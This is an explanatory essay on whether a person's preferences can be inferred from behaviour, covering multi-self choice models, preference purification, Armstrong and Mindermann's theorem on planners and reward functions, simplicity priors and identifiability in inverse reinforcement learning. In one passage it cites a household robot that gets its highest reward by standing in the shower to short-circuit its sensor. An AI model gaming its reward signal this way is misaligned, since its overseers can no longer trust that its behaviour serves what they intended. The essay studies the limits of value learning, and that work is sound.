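The proof builds rankings like these for any number of options. It starts with an option b, here the train, that the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other option a, it adds an agent that ranks a first and b second. If she chooses some a, the agent that ranks a first explains the choice. If she chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the agent that ranks the missing option first explains the choice, because b is its second choice.

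The model fits perfectly, but its explanation is absurd: the commuter never takes the bus, yet she contains a bus lover who gets control only when there is no bus. Replacing the bus lover with an agent that prefers the train to the car and the car to the bus fits just as well, so the observer can't tell which agents the commuter contains. There are 24 possible patterns of choice across the menus that can be formed from three options. A model with one ranking can explain 6 of them, and a model with two can explain all 24.

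Kalai and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the proportion of possible patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. For every N above 19, some pattern needs all N − 1 rankings. They suggest finding the smallest number of rankings that can explain a pattern, and treating the explanation as less meaningful when that number is large.

But the smallest number depends on how L works. Suppose a voter always picks the middle candidate on a line from left to right. If each choice has to follow from just one ranking, 100 candidates require more than 40 rankings. Kalai and colleagues observe that it may be better to describe the voter as balancing two opposite rankings every time. A person may therefore seem to contain dozens of agents only because the observer has assumed that the agents take turns instead of compromising.

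In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (2015), Ambrus and Rozen study agents that combine their preferences. Adding fixed values can't produce a violation of IIA, so they need rules that depend on the menu. A simple rule of this kind gives more weight to an agent with more at stake. Suppose one of the commuter's agents cares about comfort and the other about getting some reading done:

| Option | Comfort | Reading |
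|---|---|---|
| car | 6 | 0 |
| train | 4 | 3 |
| bus | 0 | 1 |

Each agent's weight is the difference between its scores for the best and worst available options. With only the train and the car, comfort has a weight of 2 and reading a weight of 3. The train scores 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17 and the car scores 12, so she takes the train. The bus is much less comfortable, so when it is running, comfort's weight rises to 6. The car now scores 36, the train 33 and the bus 3, so she drives. The same rule puts the car and the train ahead of the bus in the remaining pairs, which reproduces all four choices.

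Ambrus and Rozen show that even a fully specified rule typically doesn't make the model testable if the number of agents is unlimited. They measure irrationality by the number of IIA violations in a person's choices, and find that the number of violations a rule is guaranteed to accommodate grows linearly with the number of agents. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they add an assumption called scale-invariance, roughly that the units of utility don't matter. Apart from exceptional cases, at most five utility functions are then needed for each violation, so someone who violates IIA ten times would need at most about fifty. A particular pattern of choices may need far fewer, as the commuter's single violation does.

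So the observer has to limit both the number of agents and the rule that combines them. The second limit is especially important for Armstrong's L, which can depend on everything the person has seen. If the commuter has one agent that always wants the train and another that always wants the car, and L can choose between them in any way, then those two agents fit every possible record of her mornings, and the observer learns nothing about v.

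Bhardwaj and LiCalzi limit the rule in one of their models, where two agents divide the menus between them and control can switch only once as the menu grows. For example, a parent might let a child decide when there are only a few options and take over when there are more. Under this rule, the person can violate IIA at most once as options are removed one at a time. Suppose the commuter takes the train when she can also choose the car, the bus or a bicycle. She drives when the bicycle is unavailable, and takes the train again when the bus is unavailable as well. A two-agent model could explain these two violations if control could pass back and forth freely, but not if it can switch only once.

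For Record B, the observer could commit to a model with two agents in which habit has control after every warning and at no other time. This model would fail if she ever drove after a warning. It would also fail if she took the train on some ordinary mornings and drove on others while v and the chance of a delay stayed the same.

### Whose preferences count

Suppose this model is right and driving is worth 0.9 to the Bayesian agent. A warning appears, and the commuter puts on her coat to walk to the station. A helper who persuaded her to drive would make her 0.59 better off by the Bayesian agent's reward function, but worse off by the habit agent's. Armstrong's definition gives each agent a reward function but doesn't identify which one is the person's. L doesn't settle which agent should win, because it only describes which one does.

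One approach, taken by Kleinberg and colleagues, is to treat the preferences of the reflective agent, system 2, as the person's actual preferences, and system 1 as interfering with them. They compare a video platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of crisps. If the host refills the bowl because the guest seems to love crisps, he may make matters worse for a guest who hoped he would take it away. System 2 has some claim to authority because it looks ahead and takes system 1's behaviour into account, while system 1 only reacts to whatever is in front of it. But Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this view as an assumption, and accept that one could also describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences.

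Behavioural economists often reach a similar position by asking what a person would choose if she reasoned perfectly. Sunstein and Thaler regard a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this correction preference purification. He lists inertia among the flaws that make preferences a poor guide to a person's welfare, which seems to count against the commuter's habit agent.

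In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Its supporters blame the shell for every inconsistency and take the inner agent's rationality for granted. But some inconsistencies don't seem to come from faulty reasoning. In one experiment, students given a mug typically valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. The experiment doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the more rational choice.

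Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary person called Joe except that he has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if the cafeteria puts it at the front of the counter. If SuperReasoner also finds the cake more tempting when it is at the front, perfect reasoning may not give him a single preference that holds wherever the cake is.

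They accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. The commuter's case is less clear. Missing a warning is a mistake, but taking a familiar train need not be, since a person may value not having to make decisions early in the morning.

Purification may not need to assume a perfectly rational agent inside the person. *The econ within or the econ above* defends it without one, using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this view, a helper could criticise the commuter's decision to board the train because it doesn't fit with her own belief about the delay and liking for driving. But he could make her attitudes fit together in more than one way. She could drive, or she could decide that she likes her routine more than she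 had realised.

Another answer is to count every agent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a proposal by Green and Hojman, who explain apparently irrational choices as compromises among conflicting preferences and call a change an improvement only if all those preferences agree. This avoids favouring one agent, but it gives no advice when the agents disagree, as the commuter's do. Adding the agents' values would always give an answer. By that sum, she should drive on the morning of the warning unless the habit agent values the train over driving by more than 0.59. But the helper would still have to decide how to compare the two agents' values. Even if he could estimate how much habit influences her decisions, it might have more influence than it deserves.

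Bernheim and Rangel themselves would rather not look for preferences behind the choices. Under their criterion, discussed earlier in connection with attention, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They distinguish the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation, such as the order of a list, that may affect her choice but shouldn't affect a helper's evaluation. Suppose each ancillary condition activates a different self with its own utility function, and every menu can occur under every condition. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion then calls one option better than another exactly when every self prefers it. If the commuter's habit agent controlled her choices whenever she was in a hurry, and the Bayesian agent controlled them otherwise, she would sometimes drive after a warning and sometimes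 not, so the criterion wouldn't rank the car against the train.

When a person prefers one thing in advance and another in the moment, some people trust the advance choice because she made it calmly, while others trust the later one because only then could she appreciate what she was getting. Bernheim and Rangel argue that patterns of choice can't settle which to trust. Infante and colleagues also doubt that there is always a correct answer, but they object to Bernheim and Rangel's attempt to reduce the ambiguity by discarding choices made with impaired judgement, because they see this as another form of purification.

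In Record B, the helper's conclusion depends on which choices he discards. The commuter always takes the train after a warning, and the warning isn't an ancillary condition, because it contains real information about the train. If he counts all her choices, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion favours the train on those mornings, and he should leave her alone. If he discards the choices she made while habit was in control, he is left with only the ordinary mornings, when she drives even though the train is more reliable. He should then encourage her to drive after a warning too. Before discarding any choices, he has to decide that her habit is an impairment and not something she values, and he can't learn that from watching her take the train.

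## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the reward function

The helper could not learn whether the commuter's habit is an impairment or something she values just by watching her for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that if an observer assumes nothing about how a person turns preferences into actions, her behaviour fits every reward function equally well. A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows that she makes no mistakes.

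### What a rational person leaves open

Part of the milder ambiguity is only a matter of units. A punctual train is worth 1 to the commuter, a late train 0, and driving v. Doubling these numbers and adding 3 gives 5, 3 and 3 + 2v, which imply the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this harmless, because a helper using the new numbers would also make the same choices for her.

A second kind of ambiguity, called potential-based shaping, can mislead a helper. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward function:

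r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here β is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The reward r_h adds the discounted value of h when the person is about to enter a state and subtracts it when she acts there. The two changes cancel, so r_h leads to the same policy as r.

Suppose a commuter who drives to work must also drive home, and that β is 0.9 between morning and evening. One reward function gives her some amount for each drive. Another gives her 9 more for the morning drive and 10 less for the evening one. In the morning, the evening loss of 10 counts as 9 and cancels the extra 9, so she behaves the same way under both. Then a colleague offers to drive her car home every evening, and she can take the train back. Under the second reward function, she gets the extra 9 without losing the 10, so driving to work is much more attractive than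 under the first. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions related in this way can predict different behaviour once the consequences of actions change.

We can measure this ambiguity by counting unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| rewards to find. A policy gives only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Even if the observer knows β and the consequences of every action, he is short by one number per state, which is what h supplies. With two states and two actions, he has four unknown rewards and two known probabilities. If he must also infer the discount factor and her beliefs about what follows from each action, he has nine unknowns. The problem therefore has more unknowns than equations, not "more equations than unknowns" as Rawat and Rust write.

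They also give a reward function that fits any noisy policy perfectly: the logarithm of each action's probability. If the commuter takes the train on 80 per cent of ordinary mornings, the train gets a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the car gets log 0.2 = −1.61. Putting these numbers into the Boltzmann formula returns 80 and 20 per cent. But this function treats everything a person does as something she enjoys for its own sake. A woman who visits the dentist to avoid toothache would appear to like drilling, and a machine that relied on this function would keep booking appointments even if a pill could prevent tooth decay.

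More data can reduce this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can determine someone's rewards up to a constant by watching her in two sufficiently different environments. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how she chooses.

### Planners and compatible pairs

In the earlier calculations, the observer picked an explanation map μ and then worked out what the commuter's actions implied about v. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if he has to infer the map as well. They call it a **planner**, written p. Like μ, it turns any reward function into a policy and contains everything about the person except what she wants. A planner and a reward function form a **compatible pair** if together they give exactly the policy that the observer has seen:

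p(r) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann separate this problem from the ordinary shortage of data by supposing that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy. He can predict what she will do in every situation, so he would learn nothing more by watching her.

By their first theorem, for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner p with p(r) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including r. The theorem also shows that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function. Observing π therefore rules out no reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that could never have produced π.

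Probabilities help the observer learn about v only if he favours some planners over others before he sees any behaviour. He needs a reason, for example, to consider a planner that ignores rewards unlikely. Suppose v is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the commuter has four possible policies, because she chooses between the train and the car both when there is a warning and when there isn't. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each value of v, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each value of v, exactly 16 of them give the policy she follows. If the observer considers all 64 equally likely, her behaviour has a probability of one quarter whatever v is, so his posterior for v is the same as his prior.

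Watching her in more environments does not help either. Her behaviour across all of them is a larger policy, and for any reward function, some planner produces that policy. Asking her has the same problem, since her answer is one more action. If she says that she would rather have driven, a planner can produce that answer from a preference for the train, perhaps because she says what she thinks the helper wants to hear. Most people would believe her, but only by assuming that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

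Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions. A person's behaviour is the "is", and her reward function is the "ought" because it determines what a helper should do for her.

### What ignorance can cost

A helper who can't identify the reward function also can't find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about a robot that sees a possibly false version of its reward. In one example, a household robot gets its highest reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. It might guess that this reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes could equally be the false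 one.

Their proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the opposite of R is 1 − R. If the robot earns a total of G under R over t steps, it earns t − G under the opposite. Since any corruption is possible, one corruption makes R produce the readings the robot sees, and another makes 1 − R produce the same readings. The robot therefore has to behave the same way in both cases. Write M and m for the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R. The best total under the opposite is then t − m, and the robot's regret in the two cases is:

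under R: M − G

under 1 − R: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst totals, M − m is the largest regret any policy could have. The robot's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that maximum, whatever it does.

The same argument applies to the helper because a person's planner can hide her preferences just as a broken sensor hides the robot's reward. Suppose he must put the commuter on the train or in the car, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If he always chooses the train, she may be as much as 2 worse off than in the car. If he tosses a coin, his expected loss is at most 1. By the theorem, no policy can guarantee an expected loss below 1, so he can't improve on the coin's guarantee even by watching her for years.

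The theorem describes the worst case. A helper who has good reason to think some reward functions more likely than others can expect to do much better. The theorem shows only that the observed person's behaviour can't supply that reason. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, in comments the conference published, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem, with the corruption of the reward in the role of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting had nothing to do with inferring rewards. The reviewer disagreed, since Everitt and colleagues were also asking whether a machine could discover the true reward, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their results on simplicity instead.

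### Three explanations that explain nothing

Those results begin with three **degenerate pairs**, which fit a policy perfectly but don't usefully describe a person. The commuter's policy in Record B, taking the train after a warning and the car otherwise, illustrates how they work.

The first pair combines an indifferent planner, which returns this policy whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function r_π that gives 1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, so its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else.

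| Pair | After a warning: train, car | Without a warning: train, car | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ignores the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | lowest reward |

In the second row, taking the train after a warning and the car without one have the highest rewards. In the third row, these choices have the lowest rewards. All three pairs therefore give the policy in Record B, which no value of v could explain when the observer assumed exact Bayesian updating.

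A helper who believed the first pair would think that nothing he did mattered to her. If he believed the second, he would keep her doing what she already does. If he believed the third, he would make her drive after every warning and take the train on all other mornings, because under that reward function her own choices lose her 1 every day.

Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that ambiguity in the reward function is well known, and that existing methods perform well enough despite it. The greedy pair shows when existing methods are good enough. A machine that maximises r_π copies the person perfectly, including their mistakes, which is fine if the designers only want a copy. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, discusses what happens when they want more. The "easy" problem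 is to infer what people want with unlimited computing power and unlimited data about their behaviour. It is still hard because even perfect predictions of people's actions don't show which actions were mistakes.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives another compatible pair for every compatible pair, not only the greedy one. The negative of a planner p is defined by (−p)(r) = p(−r), so −p treats rewards as penalties. If p and r give the observed policy, then −p and −r do too, because the two minus signs cancel.

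Suppose the commuter is an exact Bayesian who always picks the better option, but she likes late trains. Her reward is −1 for a punctual train, 0 for a late one and −0.5 for driving. After a warning, the train is punctual with probability 0.308, so its expected reward is −0.308 and she takes it. Without a warning, its expected reward is −0.8, so she drives, which gives Record B. The exact Bayesian model failed earlier because the observer assumed that she prefers punctual trains.

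Reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing gives a woman with ordinary tastes, who values a punctual train at 1 and driving at 0.5, but who always picks the worse of her two options. She behaves exactly like the woman who loves late trains, yet a helper should overrule her every morning and leave the other woman alone. Almost everyone would find this second explanation absurd, but they would be relying on what they know about people, because the observed choices support both explanations equally well.

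### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists face a similar problem whenever two theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any evidence against this theory is equally evidence against general relativity, so the relative probability of the two never changes. A physicist can safely ignore the difference, because both theories make the same predictions.

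The relative probability of two compatible pairs never changes either, since both give the observed policy with certainty. But the difference matters to a helper, who acts on the reward function. A comment on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. An AI could infer that he would like to give up coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. Or it could infer that he wants heroin, since he would want it once he had tried it, and that he is mistaken to avoid it. Both theories predict the same behaviour today, but they would lead an AI to do very different things for him.

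The observer therefore has to rely on a prior to choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a prior that favours simplicity would lead to the right one. They measure simplicity by **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A million-digit number of all nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random number of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the number itself can print it. In the usual form of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability.

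The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which 0 stands for the correct account of a particular woman and every other account takes thousands of lines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to reasonable languages. They call a language reasonable if turning any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing the signs of both its parts, adds at most a small number of bits, c. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. The greedy planner, for example, is a short loop that picks the action with the highest reward.

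Proposition 7 states that in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. The proof starts from the simplest pair, whose planner produces the policy when run on its reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into an indifferent planner and add a reward of zero, which gives the first degenerate pair. These instructions add at most c bits. The other two pairs follow in the same way.

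By Proposition 8, a pair and its negative differ in complexity by at most c, because reversing two signs takes only a few instructions in a reasonable language. So even if the observer found the right account of the commuter, there would be another of nearly the same length in which she wants the opposite of everything she actually wants.

These proofs are short because most of the difficulty is in defining a reasonable language. A reviewer complained that the constant c could be large and that a draft of the paper gave no upper limit for it. If c were a million bits, being within c of the simplest pair would mean very little.

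Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. One measure adds the running time to the program's length, and another adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair does well on both measures because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower if its planner has access only to the rewards. Finding the reward for each action requires computing what the person would do, so with a hundred actions the pair runs her policy a hundred times. But if planners also have access to the program that computes the reward function, the greedy planner can detect that the program rewards doing what the policy does, run the policy once and return the answer. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair.

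Penalising complexity in only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible and the greedy planner is very simple. A mixture would get round a rule that both parts be about equally complicated. For example, the commuter could have an indifferent planner and no preferences after a warning, and on other mornings have a greedy planner and a reward for driving.

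### Whether the sensible explanation is the shortest

Neither proposition proves that a preference for simplicity would make a degenerate pair the most probable, because both hold whether or not the sensible pair is the simplest. By the sensible pair, I mean the one that matches human judgement about what the commuter wants and where she goes wrong. Suppose the simplest compatible pair is a million bits long and c is 100, so that the degenerate pairs are between 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits long. If the sensible pair is 1,050,000 bits long, the razor makes it less probable than any degenerate pair by a factor of at least 2 to the power of 49,900. If the sensible pair is itself the simplest, the razor may make it more probable than each degenerate pair by a factor of up to 2 to the power of 100.

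The argument therefore also depends on the sensible pair being much longer than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give three reasons to believe it.

Human biases are complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, people first thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair is therefore long, but human behaviour also takes a very long program to describe, so the question is which is longer.

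People have searched for a very long time for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. This is some evidence that no simple way exists, but short descriptions can be hard to find. Astronomers recorded the positions of the planets for many centuries before anyone found a short law that explained them.

The more persuasive reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, even when they agree about what someone did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people's preferences conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of behaviour can't settle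 such disputes, so the sensible pair must contain extra information that settles them.

The conjecture depends on how much extra information an account needs. Picking one of a thousand accounts of the commuter takes only ten bits, which might be less than c. But an account that requires a thousand yes-or-no judgements about what counts as a mistake takes a thousand bits if none of them follows from the others or from her behaviour. The conjecture is therefore plausible if there are many independent judgements to make about mistakes, and doubtful if those judgements follow from a few principles.

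The objection is that the sensible pair could be the simplest. If the commuter's brain really does consist of a reward function and something that plans with it, the shortest program for her behaviour might run one on the other. A degenerate pair also has to reproduce her behaviour, so its shortest version would contain the sensible pair plus a few instructions to disguise it. We could also use the sensible pair to identify which of her actions were mistakes, without making the program longer. Similarly, the law of gravity, together with the planets' starting positions, may be the shortest way to write down all their later positions, and we can also use it to work out what would have happened if they had started somewhere else.

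The draft that the reviewers saw dealt with this possibility by assumption. It took a quantity B that depends on the sensible pair, such as the size of the person's mistake in each situation, and assumed that a program for both the policy and B must be longer than a program for the policy alone by more than five times the constant. The reviewer who had complained about the constant also called this a strong, unjustified assumption, and thought that the number five had been chosen to make the proof work. After reading a response from Armstrong and Mindermann, the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, although the explanation argued only that the assumption was plausible and did not prove it.

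A better reason to doubt that the sensible pair is the shortest is that brains evolved, and the most compact description of one may not divide into what the person wants and how she pursues it. The shortest program for the commuter's behaviour might describe her neurons and how they change, with no part that corresponds to v. Adding an indifferent planner and a reward of zero to such a program would take very few bits, while specifying which features of the neurons express her preferences and which interfere with them would probably take many more.

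Even if the brain did divide neatly, the observer would still have to get the sign of the reward right. Engineers can write the same controller as a program that maximises a reward or as one of almost the same length that minimises a cost. If the shortest program for the commuter minimised a number, an observer who took that number for a reward would get all her preferences backwards. Occam's razor could favour one sign by a few bits, but which one would depend on whether the programming language made maximising or minimising slightly easier to write. To rule out the wrong sign, the observer has to assume something about people, for example that they more often succeed than fail at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observation can't supply them.

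### The same result inside the consistency definition

*Model of human (ir)rationality* still allows all three degenerate pairs. It requires the planner to consist of selective updates, partial updates, available actions and a weighting function, but Armstrong sets no limits on most of these parts.

For the indifferent pair, let g return only the action that the person in fact takes in each situation, as in the earlier explanation of Record B. The explanation map then gives the observed policy for every r, and Bayes' rule becomes

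P(r | D) = P_R(r) × 1 / 1 = P_R(r)

Every prior over preferences is consistent with her behaviour, and the posterior always equals the prior.

The greedy pair requires no limits on her rationality. If P_R includes a reward function that gives 1 for the train after a warning and 1 for the car otherwise, a perfectly rational commuter with that reward function would produce Record B. For the anti-greedy pair, L can give an agent's verdict a negative weight, so that she does whatever the agent inside her advises against. The post describes L as weighing verdicts but does not require the weights to be positive.

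The partial update u can distort the inference almost as much. Suppose the commuter updates in the wrong direction, with u(ℓ) = 1/ℓ. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a delay then divides her odds of a delay by 9, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 36, so she believes the train will be punctual with probability 36/37, or about 0.973. In Record B she takes the train after a warning, which requires v to be below 0.973, and drives without one, which requires v to be above 0.8. Every v between 0.8 and 0.973 fits both mornings, and the posterior mean of v is 0.886.

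This explanation narrows down v, but only because the observer has fixed the form of u. The table shows what he can conclude from Record B as he relaxes his assumptions but keeps the values of 1 for a punctual train and 0 for a late one.

| What the observer assumes | Values of v that fit Record B |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian updating | none |
| u(ℓ) = 1/ℓ | 0.8 to 0.973 |
| u may be any function of ℓ | 0.8 to 1 |
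| u may be any function of the observation | 0 to 1 |
| g may allow only the observed action | 0 to 1 |

In the third row, u can make her almost certain that the train will be punctual after a warning, so v can be anything above 0.8, up to 1. The lower limit holds because a morning without a message gives her nothing to misinterpret. The fourth row uses Armstrong's third form of u, in which the absence of a warning can also count as an observation. If v is 0.5, u might lead her to give the train a 90 per cent chance of being punctual after a warning and a 30 per cent chance without one. A similar choice of u works for every v between 0 and 1.

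A theory that keeps its parts fixed can fail, as the exact Bayesian model did. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this to test AI models. It takes the axioms that characterise a chosen notion of rationality and checks whether a model's choices violate any of them. The test doesn't require specifying which prior or utility function the model should have. This is an advantage for testing rationality, but it also means that a model can pass without having the utility function its designers wanted.

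## Assumptions that make preferences recoverable, and what happens when they are wrong

To infer preferences from behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the person decides. Some researchers assume a complete decision rule, others assume only a list of possible biases, and a few would rather study the person's internal decision process directly. An observer who assumes more can infer more from the same behaviour, but has more ways to be wrong.

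### A known decision rule

Economists and IRL researchers usually assume that they know everything about a person except her reward function. They take her to be Boltzmann-rational with a known noise parameter α and a known discount factor β, and to have correct beliefs about what her actions lead to. These assumptions let them predict what people will do in circumstances that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate. The researchers estimated what Danes want from their cars, and used the estimates to calculate that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

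Even with a known decision rule, potential-based shaping leaves the observer short by one number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show what the missing numbers are:

r(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) is the value the person expects from being in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The observer can estimate π by counting how often she takes each action, so if he knew V he could calculate r. But Cao and colleagues prove that her behaviour in a single environment does not constrain V. Whatever V he chooses, the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the policy he saw. Many IRL methods in effect make V the same in every state, which assumes that people consider only the next reward. Under that assumption, a woman who goes to the dentist seems to enjoy having her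 teeth drilled.

Suppose the commuter gets no warnings, each train journey is worth 0.8 to her, α is 5, and β is 0.9 between morning and evening. Driving to work is worth x and driving home is worth y. If she drives in, she has to drive back, so taking the car is worth x + 0.9y, while the train is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52. She drives on 14.8 per cent of mornings. The observer works out from the Boltzmann formula that the car is worth 0.35 less than the train, so x + 0.9y = 1.17. But the observer can't tell whether she likes the drive in and dislikes the drive home, with x = 0.9 and y = 0.3, or finds them equally dull, with both worth about 0.62.

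One solution is to use an **anchor action**, whose reward the observer already knows. With one anchor in every state, the formula gives as many equations as there are unknown values of V, so he can solve for all of them. The train is an anchor in the morning. In the evening, with the car at the office, her only option is to drive home, so he needs to know y. Economists often create an anchor by setting the reward for one action to zero by convention. If the observer sets y to 0, he gets x = 1.17, which fits her present behaviour exactly. But suppose a colleague offers to drive the car home so that she can return by train. The observer will predict that she drives in on 86 per cent of those mornings, but because the true value of x is 0.9, she does so on 62 per cent.

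Those mornings also provide the other solution, a second environment in which to watch her. On those mornings, the evening is the same whether she drives in or not, so her choice depends only on x and the 0.8 for the train. A rate of 62 per cent means x is 0.1 higher than 0.8, so x is 0.9. The ordinary mornings then give y = 0.3. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if adding a constant is the only change to the reward function that would leave her behaviour the same in both. Watching two people can also work, if they share a reward function but discount the future differently. A deadline can work too, under certain conditions, because someone who must return a hired car on Friday will treat it differently on Monday and on Thursday.

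In practice the two environments need to differ a lot. If the colleague had only a 5 per cent chance of taking the car, the commuter would drive on 16.3 per cent of mornings instead of 14.8, and the observer would need several thousand mornings of each kind to be reasonably sure of the difference. It helps if the observer can choose the environments, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a method for an observer who can set up any environment. The number of environments he needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error he will accept, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments.

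Some preferences still can't be recovered. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result for situations containing something the person can't influence, such as the weather. The commuter may love sunny mornings, but adding 1 to the value of every option whenever the sun shines doesn't change any of her choices, so a helper can't infer this preference from them. This matters only if the helper is considering moving her to another climate.

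More environments help because her reward function stays the same across them and the observer knows the decision rule that determines how her policy changes. Each new environment therefore adds equations without adding unknowns. When the planner is unknown, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, each environment also adds an unknown, which is how she responds to it. For example, she might drive more often on the colleague's days because she feels rude turning down the offer, in which case a rate of 62 per cent is compatible with any x.

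The observer must also be right about her beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is only an even chance that the colleague will remember to take the car. She then drives on 35 per cent of those mornings. If the observer assumes she is certain the colleague will remember, he will conclude that x is 0.675 and y is 0.55. He will then think she prefers the train to the morning drive, when she actually prefers the drive.

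Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an agent grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the actual effects there. They write about AI systems, but the same difficulty applies to anyone with a model of the world. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly what two treatments do for its patients, some of whom have a certain blood pressure naturally. Doctors then want to use it for patients who have that blood pressure because of another drug. Two causal models agree on everything the AI has seen but differ on the new patients. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of them and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, so an observer can't tell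 which treatment it will choose. An observer who compares two environments therefore has to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct in both, and good evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

### A short list of biases

An observer who is unwilling to assume that he knows the decision rule may still be willing to assume that it is one of a few. Evans and colleagues did this in the study of the café and the doughnut shop. They describe an agent by its reward function, initial beliefs, type, noise parameter α and a number k that sets how steep its hyperbolic discounting is.

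The type specifies whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it foresees the consequences. A **naive** agent plans as though it will value things later just as it does now. It takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A **sophisticated** agent with similar preferences predicts that it would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

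Evans and colleagues give each unknown a uniform prior and apply Bayes' rule to all of them together:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is one complete combination of reward function, beliefs, type, k and α. A computer calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each combination in a grid. The calculation covers preferences and biases jointly, so a conclusion about one affects the other. If an agent heads for the café and ends up with a doughnut, it is either very noisy or naive. A naive agent must value the café more than the doughnuts, or it wouldn't have set off for the café, but not so much more that it could resist them. An agent that takes the long way to the café might be avoiding temptation, or, if there is a closed noodle shop in the area, it might have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

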